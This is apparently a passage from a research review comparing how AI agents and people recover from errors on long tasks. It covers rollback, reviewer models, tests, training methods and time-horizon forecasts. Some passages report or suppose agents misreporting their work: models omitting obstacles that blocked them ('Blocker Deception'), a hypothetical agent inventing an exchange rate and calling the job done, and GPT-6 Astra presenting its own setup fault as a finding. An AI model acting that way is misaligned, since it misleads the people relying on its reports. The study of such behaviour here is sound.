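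Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed examples can make a model's judgment look better than it is. An agent that reliably finds errors in prepared examples may miss similar ones in work it has just done.

An outside observer can partly predict from an agent's record whether the agent will repair an error. Duan and colleagues built a system that makes this prediction from up to five steps, ending with the error. In a test on 238 errors, it identified 59–75% of those that the three desktop agents left unrepaired, and about 70% of its predictions that an error would go unrepaired were correct. GLM-5.3-Flash, given the same steps without the system's extra training, identified 44–57%.

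This system starts from a step already known to be wrong, so it can't show whether confidence would reveal the error. It also doesn't ask the agent for its own view. None of the experiments described here compares an agent's confidence after each step of a long task with whether that step was right. Someone could run this test with Duan and colleagues' labels by replaying the runs up to each step and asking the same models how sure they were.

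### From noticing to diagnosis

A study that records only whether an agent noticed an error and whether it fixed it can't show why a noticed error went unfixed. The agent may have failed to find the cause, or it may have found the cause and failed to write the fix.

*Code Reffix* (2026) separates failures to notice errors from failures to repair them in programming. It tested 14 models on explaining what is wrong with a piece of code and, separately, on repairing it, using reference explanations. In small models, weak explanations were a major obstacle to repair. The result doesn't show that leading models have the same weakness.

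*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (2025) scores error recognition and error correction in tool use separately, on 910 cases with planted errors. Separate scores matter because two agents that each fix 40% of errors can need different help. If one notices 80% and fixes half of those, while the other notices 40% and fixes them all, teaching better repairs could help only the first.

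Diagnosis probably gets harder as an error ages. Many of the errors in *CRITICTOOL* (2025), such as choosing the wrong tool or giving it a wrong value, concern a single call, so the agent has only one place to look. *ParaRecover* (2026) also includes errors that have spread over several rounds of work and runs in which several errors combine, and it puts both in a harder category than errors from the previous round. The rule about cents would belong in the harder category, since later code depends on it.

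An agent doesn't always need a wrong result from a tool to notice an error. Li and Cai describe an agent that had to set a budget of 20,000 yuan on an account that used dollars. It correctly converted the amount to $2,857.14 but set the budget to 20,000, and the software reported no error. In its next step, the agent reread what it had done, noticed that the figure was in yuan and changed the budget. It was helped by having the correct figure in its record, which the agent in the yen example did not have.

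### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent may also notice an obstacle, fail to overcome it and not tell anyone. Suppose the order script needs a file of exchange rates and the file is missing. The agent could report this and stop, or it could make up a rate, finish the script and describe the job as done. In the second case, the person who asked for the script would have no reason to look for the file.

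*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The effect of the instructions suggests that the models had often already noticed the obstacles, because telling an agent to report obstacles does little if it isn't aware of any. This evidence is indirect, since the instructions might also have made the models look harder for obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", which better fits the explanation that the models had already noticed them.

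Duan and colleagues count an error as recognised if the agent acknowledges it or takes a step clearly aimed at fixing it. An agent that sees an error but carries on without mentioning it would therefore look the same as one that never saw it. Agents may have noticed some of the 678 unrepaired errors in this way, and better error detection would not help with those.

An agent that hides the obstacle also loses the chance of help from a colleague who has the exchange rates.

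### People and agents with the same errors

Nobody appears to have given people and agents the same planted errors in the same long task. Panko's students found 63% of eight errors planted in a spreadsheet, and Tsui's models corrected planted errors in mathematics problems, but the two studies used different errors, materials and instructions. The students also knew to look for errors, while an agent in the middle of a project usually has no such warning.

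A fair experiment could use a half-finished order script that contains the rule about cents. One group of programmers and agents would be told only to finish the script, a second would also be told that it contains an error, and a third would be told which line is wrong. The table gives invented results for such an experiment.

| Information given | Programmers who repair the error | Agents that repair the error |
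|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| The script contains an error | 60% | 60% |
| Line 12 is wrong | 90% | 90% |

In this example, the programmers and the agents both repair 90% of errors when told which line is wrong and 60% when told only that there is an error, so they are equally good at finding the line and fixing it. They differ only in noticing errors, since without a warning the programmers repair 40% and the agents 20%. If the agents had instead repaired 20% without a warning, 25% when told there was an error and 90% when told the line, their main weakness would be diagnosis, which here means finding the line.

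Since both groups would inherit someone else's error, the experiment would not show any special difficulty they have with their own errors. In a second version, each programmer and agent could write the script from the dollar files alone. Only those who adopted the rule about cents would then receive the file with yen in it.

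## Whether added checks, rollback and training supply what agents lack

Developers often add parts such as tests, a reviewer or a way to undo work to help an agent recover from errors. Each addition also tests whether the agent was limited by not having that part. If the agent completes more tasks with the part than without it, the lack of it was a limitation.

A remedy that works for agents helps explain why people do better only if people already have something like it and agents don't. Writing tests before the code, for example, helps people too. In a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, it reduced defects by up to 90% and increased development time by up to 35%.

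### Tests written by people and by agents

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gives a group of agents the tests that a correct program must pass. One agent reads the code and proposes a change. The harness runs the tests, and a separate agent studies each failing test and reports the cause. The first agent uses the reports to propose a new change to the original code. This repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out.

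They tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, although their system couldn't run 45 of them.

| Who wrote the tests | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | 68.0% | $4.12 |
| People | 94.3% | $1.01 |

The agents' own tests worked almost as well as human-written ones when they were valid, meaning that they failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct fix. The system solved 93.3% of the issues where every agent-written test was valid. Those issues were probably easier to understand, however. The human tests also decided whether an issue counted as solved, and the cost given for them leaves out the time people spent writing them. Still, the result suggests that these agents were better at reaching a stated goal than at working out what the goal should be.

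Telling agents to write more tests doesn't seem to help much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same 500 issues. GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 359. When the instructions asked for tests, it again solved 359 but produced 20% more text. Two other models, when told not to write test files, solved 13 and 9 fewer issues and read 49% and 33% less text. None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant, but with one run per issue the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

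An agent that believes amounts are in cents will write a test that expects 1,200 yen to become 12.00, and its script will pass.

### Error messages from a proof checker

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner experiment, because a program can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took proofs that two models had got wrong and gave each model four new tries per problem. They varied what the model saw before trying again.

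| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to prove the theorem | 45 solved | 34 solved |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier try had failed | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and the checker's error message | 40 | 12 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proof, which they often copied. A failed proof of another theorem did not have this effect. This resembles self-conditioning, though Qwen ran without the reasoning that protected similar models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

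The error message offset most of the damage with Qwen but not with DeepSeek-Prover. Even with Qwen, most of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used an outdated version of Lean. *MathAdv* (2026) also reports that checker feedback works best on local errors, such as wrong syntax, and doesn't reliably fix a wrong proof strategy. Proof checkers thus seem to help more with slips in execution than with mistakes in planning.

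Repairing a failed attempt didn't beat starting afresh in any of Li and Li's comparisons. Over 64 tries at 11 problems, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 25% of the time when it kept its failed proofs and error messages, and 75% when it started afresh each time. Qwen's figures were 45% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the history also raised Qwen's input from 115 tokens per try to about 9,100.

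Studies that leave out this comparison can overstate the benefit of feedback. When *OProver* (2026) removed checker feedback from a system trained to use it, success on one set of problems fell from 31.9% to 22.4%. But the version without feedback also had only the first round of tries, so some of the drop may come from having fewer tries.

A better error message can still save effort. In *ShannonProver* (2026), agents that saw more detail about the state of a proof kept making errors but spent far less of their budget recovering from them.

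### When a reviewer helps

Many tasks have no proof checker or complete set of tests, so developers ask a second model to review the work. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, the reviewer catches 8 of the 10 errors and rejects 99 of the 990 correct steps, so only 8 of its 107 objections are right.

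If the agent fixes every error the reviewer catches, the value of the review depends on how often the agent makes a correct step wrong in response to a false objection.

| Response to false objections | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 13% |
| Spoils none of the correct steps | 2 | 67% |
| Spoils 5% of them | 7 | 25% |
| Spoils 10% of them | 12 | 9% |

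If the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, the review does harm once the agent spoils more than about 8% of the correct steps that the reviewer rejects. If the agent gets 10% wrong, that threshold rises to 89%. A reviewer that helps an error-prone agent can therefore harm a more accurate one.

The errors that the reviewer misses also limit how much it can help. Even if its false objections did no damage, a reviewer that caught 80% of errors would let the agent manage tasks at most five times as long. As with people, adding a second reviewer raises that limit only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

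In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that a reviewer can do harm even when it predicts failure well. Their reviewer was a small model trained to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the first as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

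Say the agent fails a share p of tasks on its own. The reviewer rescues a share r of those failures but ruins a share d of the successes. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only when p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's simulated household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the reviewer would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B failed 89%. On the full set of tasks, the best version of the review raised its success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

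The review either had no effect on stronger agents or made them worse. On questions that require facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to at best 38.5%, while GLM-4.7's was at best unchanged at 70%. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect predictions of failure would have added only 4 to 8 points. But their reviewer gave only a probability of failure, whereas a colleague would usually explain what was wrong.

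Anthropic had more success in 2026 with a reviewer that lists specific faults. In its harness for building applications, one agent writes a specification, a second writes the code, and a third clicks through the running program and fails it if any of several scores is too low. A single agent asked to build a tool for making video games produced one whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison rests on one run of each, and some of the improvement may have come from the specification rather than the reviewer.

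The reviewer also needed several rounds of tuning. At first it found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the harness built a music program in about four hours for $124, and the reviewer still found that the record button recorded nothing. On tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, the reviewer was an unnecessary expense.

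### Why rollback differs from repair

When an agent repairs a script, it edits the current version, including whatever it has built on the error. With rollback, the harness restores an earlier saved state instead. If the agent has spent an hour adding special cases to the tax function, restoring a copy of the script saved before then removes all of them, even those the agent has forgotten.

A harness can restore only what it controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always cut back an agent's context but can only partly restore the outside world. If the agent has emailed wrong totals to customers, restoring the script won't recall the emails.

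One alternative is a compensating action, such as a second email with the correct totals. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans a compensating action for each step in advance and, after a failure, runs these actions in reverse order. Another alternative is to delay outgoing actions, as in *Cordon* (2026), where a harness holds them in an outbox until it has checked the whole sequence. Both approaches are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world.

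Rollback also requires knowing which earlier state was sound. Suppose the harness saves the script every ten minutes and the agent adopts the rule about cents in the fifth minute. If the agent sees wrong totals after an hour, it might restore the copy from minute 50, which still has the error. Only the copy from the start is free of it.

Researchers can spare agents the difficulty of finding a sound earlier state by choosing one for them. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that operate computers through the screen did better when researchers returned them to an earlier state known to be sound than after a reset of the environment. This shows that returning to a sound state helps, but not that agents can find one themselves.

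### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let agents choose for themselves. The method works as follows:

1. At each decision, the harness saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace.
2. An agent that thinks it is stuck asks for a list of earlier states, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. It picks one and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The harness restores the files and the context from that point and adds the note.
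5. The agent continues from there.

They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements hidden from the agent. After each submission, a program reported to the agent the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
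| Start over with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Return to a chosen earlier state, with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The safety model checked for dangerous actions rather than mistakes. It also blocked an action whenever its verdict was unreadable, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly with it.

In one task, an agent repaired an astronomy library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the exact files. One that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed on all 26 further attempts. A third returned to the moment before it ran the program, so it kept its repairs and finished the task.

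The clearest evidence comes from 50 runs that had already failed. Zhuang and colleagues made two copies of each run and told both to try a different approach. Copies that could also roll back to an earlier point recovered 30% of the time, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% with the full method to 65.9% when the harness restored the files but not the context, and to 51.2% without the note. When the harness restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for simply continuing. The agent's record then described files that no longer existed, the kind of mismatch that also hurt agents' performance in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments.

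These gains depend on an outside program to identify that the agents' work was wrong and where it first failed. The tasks may also favour rollback, because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, rollback raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of four tasks, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%. For GPT-5.4 mini, rollback's advantage over restarting wasn't statistically significant.

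Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens, so the strategies could differ in how many they used. More steps probably wouldn't have helped the agents that only continued, since their success levelled off early.

### Training models to recover

Training could reduce the need for outside help by teaching the model when to stop and reconsider. In Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, a model attempts the same task several times. The method finds points where attempts with the same beginning diverge and reach different results. A stronger model compares a poor attempt with a better one and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The model then continues from a saved state of the poor attempt, with the hint in its context.

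Training rewards the new actions according to how much better the second attempt ends. It leaves the hint out of the context so that the model learns to recover without one. The method also writes hints for attempts that loop.

The training method Li and Cai tested raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two sets of tool-use tasks from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 42.8% for the best competing method. They added its parts one at a time, which shows where the gain came from.

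| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 41.3% |
| With more precise credit for each action | 43.2% |
| With practice at recovery as well | 45.4% |

Practice at recovery therefore accounts for about two of the six points. With standard training, the model later fixed close to the same share of its wrong steps as the untrained model, which fixed 19%. Practice at recovery raised that share by only 2.5 points, which would let an agent manage tasks about 3% longer at a constant error rate. Most of the improvement must come from making fewer errors. On telecoms customer service tasks, the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

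The method needs a stronger model to write the hints, but only during training. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also scored higher with this method than with standard training after generating the same amount of text.

Other researchers train agents that operate graphical interfaces, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples. GUI-Reflection turns successful runs into examples of errors and trains models to detect, explain and correct them. InfiGUIAgent is trained to compare the result it expected with the result it got. Klein's fire officers made a similar comparison when they watched for the smoke to change colour.

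*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) produces such training examples by adding a second model that looks for errors and advises the agent. Agents noticed 60.4% of their errors without this model and 67.1% when it could draw on past runs. When it also gave advice, they succeeded after 46.1% of errors. These figures come from making the examples and don't measure how well a model does after training on them. The paper gives an example of one risk of such training, over-reflection, in which the model keeps reconsidering its work.

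### Whether recovery belongs in the model or the harness

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that whether an agent finishes a long task increasingly depends on its harness. Results from AgentRewind support this view, since it raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 16 to 26 points in three harnesses without changing the model. With rollback, GPT-5.4 also completed more tasks than the best of seven models without it, Qwen3.7-Max (73.2%).

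The survey also describes a 2025 comparison of how well three models fixed their own errors without help. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. If better models make errors that are harder for them to find, they will still need outside checks. But the strongest model's errors came from harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be worse than GPT-3.5 at fixing the same errors.

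*Lost in Recovery* argues that the model itself must be able to recover, because rollback is often impossible in ordinary software and the agent has to return to a sound state on its own. Anthropic's experience also suggests that better models can make parts of a harness unnecessary. Its engineers dropped context resets with Claude Opus 4.5 and stopped dividing the work into small stages with Opus 4.6.

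The choice of model also made a larger difference than rollback did in AgentRewind's tests. In the same harness without rollback, the seven models completed between 28.0% and 73.2% of the tasks, a range of 45 points. But the effects of model and rollback can't be fully separated, because rollback helped some models more than others. It added 26 points for GPT-5.4 but only 17 for GPT-5.4 mini.

Chen and colleagues call the division between model and harness an open measurement problem. Researchers could make progress by testing several models with and without each part of a harness, at the same cost. But some of the division is already clear. Training can't enable a model to restore a deleted file that nobody saved, or to discover a currency that appears nowhere in its files. Saved states are also of little use to a model that can't tell when it needs to restore one.

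### Human mechanisms and their agent counterparts

The ratings in this table are about whether each counterpart helps agents, not whether the human mechanism explains people's success on long tasks.

| Human mechanism | Nearest agent counterpart | Evidence that it helps agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing one's own error | Training on recovery | Weak: small models fixed slightly more of their errors |
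| Knowing what the right result looks like | Tests and proof checkers | Strong for valid tests from people; weak for tests that agents write themselves; mixed for proof checkers |
| Dropping a failing approach but keeping the good work | Rollback with a note | Moderate: large gains on one set of tasks, small on another, both with outside feedback |
| Taking a fresh look at a problem | Starting over | Mixed: better than repair for short proofs, but helped on one set of long tasks and hurt on another |
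| Remembering the lesson but not every failed attempt | Restoring an earlier context and adding a note | Moderate: removing either part lowered success, in one study |
| Having a colleague review the work | A reviewer model | Mixed: bare warnings often did harm; specific criticism helped in one company's account |
| Correcting a message already sent | Compensating actions and outboxes | Weak: few systems have them |
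| Asking for help when unsure | An agent that asks a person | None from these experiments, which didn't test it |

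## Whether the gap would persist as time horizons grow

Agents' time horizons have been doubling every few months, while human ability has stayed about the same. People could keep an advantage on very long tasks, in reliability, or on work without clear feedback, and these gaps could close at different times. An agent might do better than most people on a week-long programming task but still fail too often on short tasks to run a company's payroll unsupervised.

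### Very long tasks

Suppose agents' medians keep growing while the success curves keep their shape. Hamilton's fit gives people a median of about 1.5 hours and a κ of 0.37, and a typical leading agent a κ of 0.7, though the human value is disputed because the fit pools people and tasks of different kinds. An agent with a median of 3 hours then does better than people on short tasks, but people overtake it at about 6.5 hours. The curves cross at the task length t where

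(t / human median)^0.37 = (t / agent median)^0.7

The table repeats the calculation for longer medians and for METR's type of curve. The METR columns use a slope β of 0.53 for people and 0.84, close to GPT-5's slope, for agents.

| Agent's median | Crossing, Weibull curve | Success of both there | Crossing, METR's type of curve | Success of both there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 6.5 hours | 30% | 10 hours | 27% |
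| 12 hours | just over 123 hours | 3% | about 420 hours | 5% |
| 48 hours | about 2,300 hours | below 0.01% | about 18,000 hours | 0.7% |

These figures are illustrative, and small changes to the fits change them a lot. For example, if some of the flatness comes from pooling people of different ability and the human κ is really 0.5, the crossing for an agent with a 12-hour median would be at about 2,200 hours. But in every version, as the agent's median grows, people keep their advantage only on tasks that almost nobody finishes.

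METR estimates a 12-hour median for Opus 4.6. An agent with that median would already be ahead of the human baseliners on every task METR had in early 2026. METR noted in March that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. People could therefore lose their measured advantage on tasks of this kind even if agents never developed a flatter curve.

Extending METR's fit of human success rates to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%. Employees finish ordinary month-long projects far more often than that, partly because employers choose work they know how to do and partly because colleagues help. METR's longer tasks are also much harder than its short ones, so a month-long task that continued the trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem than writing a lot of routine code.

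### Comparing agents with people directly

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring an agent's human-relative horizon, which is the longest task on which the agent still succeeds more often than METR's human baseliners. The argument is that a fixed target success rate of 50% or 80% makes little sense for tasks on which people succeed 22% of the time.

Measured this way, agents' human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while their 50% horizons doubled every 7 months over the same period. Part of this difference would arise even if κ never changed. In the Weibull example, doubling the agent's median multiplies the crossing by 4.35, so if the median doubles every 7 months, the crossing doubles every 3.3 months.

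The measure becomes unstable when an agent's curve is nearly as flat as the human one. On METR's type of curve, with h for the median and subscripts a and h for agents and humans, the crossing is at

log t = (β_a · log h_a − β_h · log h_h) / (β_a − β_h)

As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and the human-relative horizon can become enormous. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. METR's human curve gives a success rate below one in 100,000 at that length, so the figure shows only that the two fitted curves were almost parallel.

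Stronger human attempts would completely change the estimate of Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon. If well-motivated people succeeded about twice as often as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 36 minutes. The proposal's author warned against taking the larger figure, based on METR's existing baselines, literally and concluded that METR needed better ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. That bias would also matter more for human-relative horizons than for ordinary ones, because it would change how steeply human success falls as tasks get longer.

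The forecast date for agents to match people on tasks of every length moved less, from early to late 2026. Checking that forecast would require new attempts at long tasks by people with a good reason to finish them.

### Whether a horizon could be unlimited

A worker who noticed and repaired every error would never fail just because a task was long. Some forecasters take this further, arguing that if AI eventually succeeds at least 80% of the time on any task people can do, its 80% horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so they conclude that the horizon's growth must speed up at some point.

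The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, builds this idea into its model with a parameter d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before. If progress is steady and the first doubling takes T months, all the later doublings together take a finite time when d is below 1:

T · (1 + d + d² + …) = T / (1 − d)

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the one before (d = 0.92), the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, but if every doubling takes the same time (d = 1), it never does. In one version of the model, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

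METR's data are of limited use for choosing d. METR compared several trends for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have grown faster since then, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster but steady rate.

Some errors can't be undone, which is the main objection to an unlimited horizon. An agent may delete the only copy of a file or send customers the wrong totals. If such an error ruins the task and happens once in 1,000 hours on average, the 50% horizon is 693 hours, even if the agent repairs every other error. If it happens once in 10,000 hours, the horizon is about 6,900 hours. Halving the rate of these errors doubles the horizon, but any constant rate above zero keeps it finite.

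A horizon can also be unlimited at one success rate and short at another. For example, the worker who makes about one error an hour and takes an hour to fix each one levels off at 37% success, so their 35% horizon is unlimited, but their 50% horizon is only 71 minutes. If each repair took 13 minutes, the 80% horizon would be unlimited too. Even with those faster repairs, adding one unrecoverable error per 1,000 hours would lower success on a 1,000-hour task from 80% to about 30%.

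The objection assumes that the risk of ruin doesn't fall over time. Suppose instead that a project has a 10% chance of ruin in its first month, and that this risk halves every month. Its chance of avoiding ruin would stay above 81% however long it ran. People might reduce their risk in a similar way on a project they come to know well. Zhao's analysis left open whether agents do too.

Much also depends on what counts as ruining the task. If an agent is writing a video game with 100 levels and the customer needs 80 of them to work, a few broken levels don't ruin the project, but if every level has to work, one unnoticed error is enough to ruin it.

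The forecasters' argument is strongest if agents fail long tasks because those tasks are hard. A sufficiently capable agent might then find all of them easy, and its horizon would rise sharply. But if agents mostly fail through small random errors spread over many steps, each doubling of the horizon requires halving the rate of unrepaired errors, and nothing makes later doublings easier. METR's longer tasks are also harder, so its trend fits either explanation.

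People don't meet the forecasters' standard on METR's tasks either, since they fail half of the 90-minute ones. An AI could match people on every one of these tasks and still have a short 80% horizon.

### Reliability at 80% and 99%

Fixed curve shapes put agents at the greatest disadvantage at high reliability. With κ = 0.7, an agent's 99% horizon is always 0.24% of its 50% horizon. The table shows the horizons of an agent whose 50% horizon is 100 hours. It also shows how long after the 50% horizon each of the others reaches a given length, if all of them double every four months.

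| Success rate | Horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 hours | None |
| 80% | 20 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 2.4 hours | 21 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 months |

So an agent that finishes half of all 100-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Like the crossing, this figure is an illustration based on a disputed fit. Other curves with the same median would also put the 99% horizon far below 100 hours. A constant hazard would give 87 minutes, and METR's type of curve with a slope of 1 would give about an hour.

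If the shapes stayed fixed, the reliability problem would not be permanent. The horizon at every success rate would double at the same pace, so agents would eventually reach each level of reliability, though later. A company that needs 99% success on day-long jobs would have to wait until the median horizon reached about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

The 14-minute figure doesn't show a gap between agents and people, because the fit to human data doesn't hold at such high success rates. Trivial tasks provide better evidence, and METR's March analysis mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of them.

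A person who fails one trivial task in 200 has a 99% chance of getting two in a row right, but only a 61% chance of getting 100 in a row right. People can therefore be 99% reliable over a long job only if they, their colleagues or their tools catch most of the errors. If people have a lasting advantage in reliability, it probably comes more from recovering from errors than from avoiding them.

### Whether the shape of the curve is changing

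There is no clear sign that agents' curves are getting steeper or flatter. Steeper curves would shrink the delays in the table by bringing the 80% and 99% horizons closer to the median, while flatter curves would shrink the human advantage on very long tasks.

According to METR, 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates, which it hasn't measured. Hamilton saw no consistent change in κ as models got stronger, and suggested that making models larger might not by itself give them a more human curve. He also warned that the estimates rest on little data, especially for early models that failed almost every task.

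The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also reflects the curve's shape, since a flatter curve has a larger ratio. In METR's data from the end of 2025, the ratio was 3.5 for GPT-3.5, 6.8 for o1, 5.2 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In an analysis by the person who proposed the human-relative measure, OpenAI's models showed a statistically significant trend toward flatter curves. Across all companies, the trend became significant only when Opus 4.5, which had an unusually high ratio of 10.6, was added.

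Much of this variation may be noise. In its March analysis, METR left out each group of similar tasks in turn and predicted how agents would do on it. The predictions were best when all agents shared the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result with METR's public data, where the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Fitting a separate slope for each agent therefore seems to add more error than information, so any trend in the slopes is hard to trust.

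The 80% horizon also depends heavily on how researchers analyse the data. The table gives METR's estimates from March.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves, for recent models | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths, for the best models | About 30% lower | About 20% higher |
| Counting every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 | Almost doubles, to over 2 hours |

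Each of these changes brings the two horizons closer together, so METR's usual method may make agents' curves look flatter than they are. Until March, an error in the fitting method made them look flatter still. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the last row of the table, giving Opus 4.6 a better record lowers its 50% horizon. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and without them it can fall more steeply. An agent that became more reliable on short tasks could therefore move away from the human κ of 0.37 while getting strictly better, so developers have no reason to aim for that value.

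The tasks themselves might also make the two horizons grow at different rates for a while. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, so a small improvement can move a horizon quickly through that range, and the 80% horizon passes through it later than the 50% horizon does.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Long tasks include many easy steps, so consistency on easy questions matters too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

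The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the average fell to 85.8%. Given four tries, these models could solve every group, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so consistently.

Across all 18 models, the share of questions a model got right at least once in four tries was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time. The best models were near the low end of that range, so consistency on easy questions seems to improve with ability.

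Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from questions about images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This is a reason for caution about relying on self-checking, because an agent that misreads a chart may misread it again when it looks back.

The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The models also answered in a single turn without tools, whereas an agent that can run a program and see the result has more chances to recover. People slip on easy questions too, so a fair comparison would require people to get every variant right every time.

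### Work without clear feedback

A program checks the results of most of METR's tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to reward good results. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The gap between humans and AI agents could therefore last longer in this kind of work than in other kinds.

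METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test does. The second finding suggests that some runs counted as successes in time-horizon data contain faults that would lead a customer to reject the work. Horizons on automatically scored tasks could therefore grow without those faults becoming rarer.

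In the November evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring an argument takes little time, so task length can't explain that result. Agents could have very long horizons on programming tasks and still do this short task worse than people.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

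An average of 65% is further from a finished job than it sounds. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the models' submissions.

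GPT-6 Astra failed to recover from a mistake in a small experiment it ran on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It saw the missing answers but presented them as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own setup. Nothing had crashed and the explanation fitted the data, but an experienced researcher might have been suspicious of so many empty answers.

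The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the average score down, so 65% understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. In a later round of tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees.

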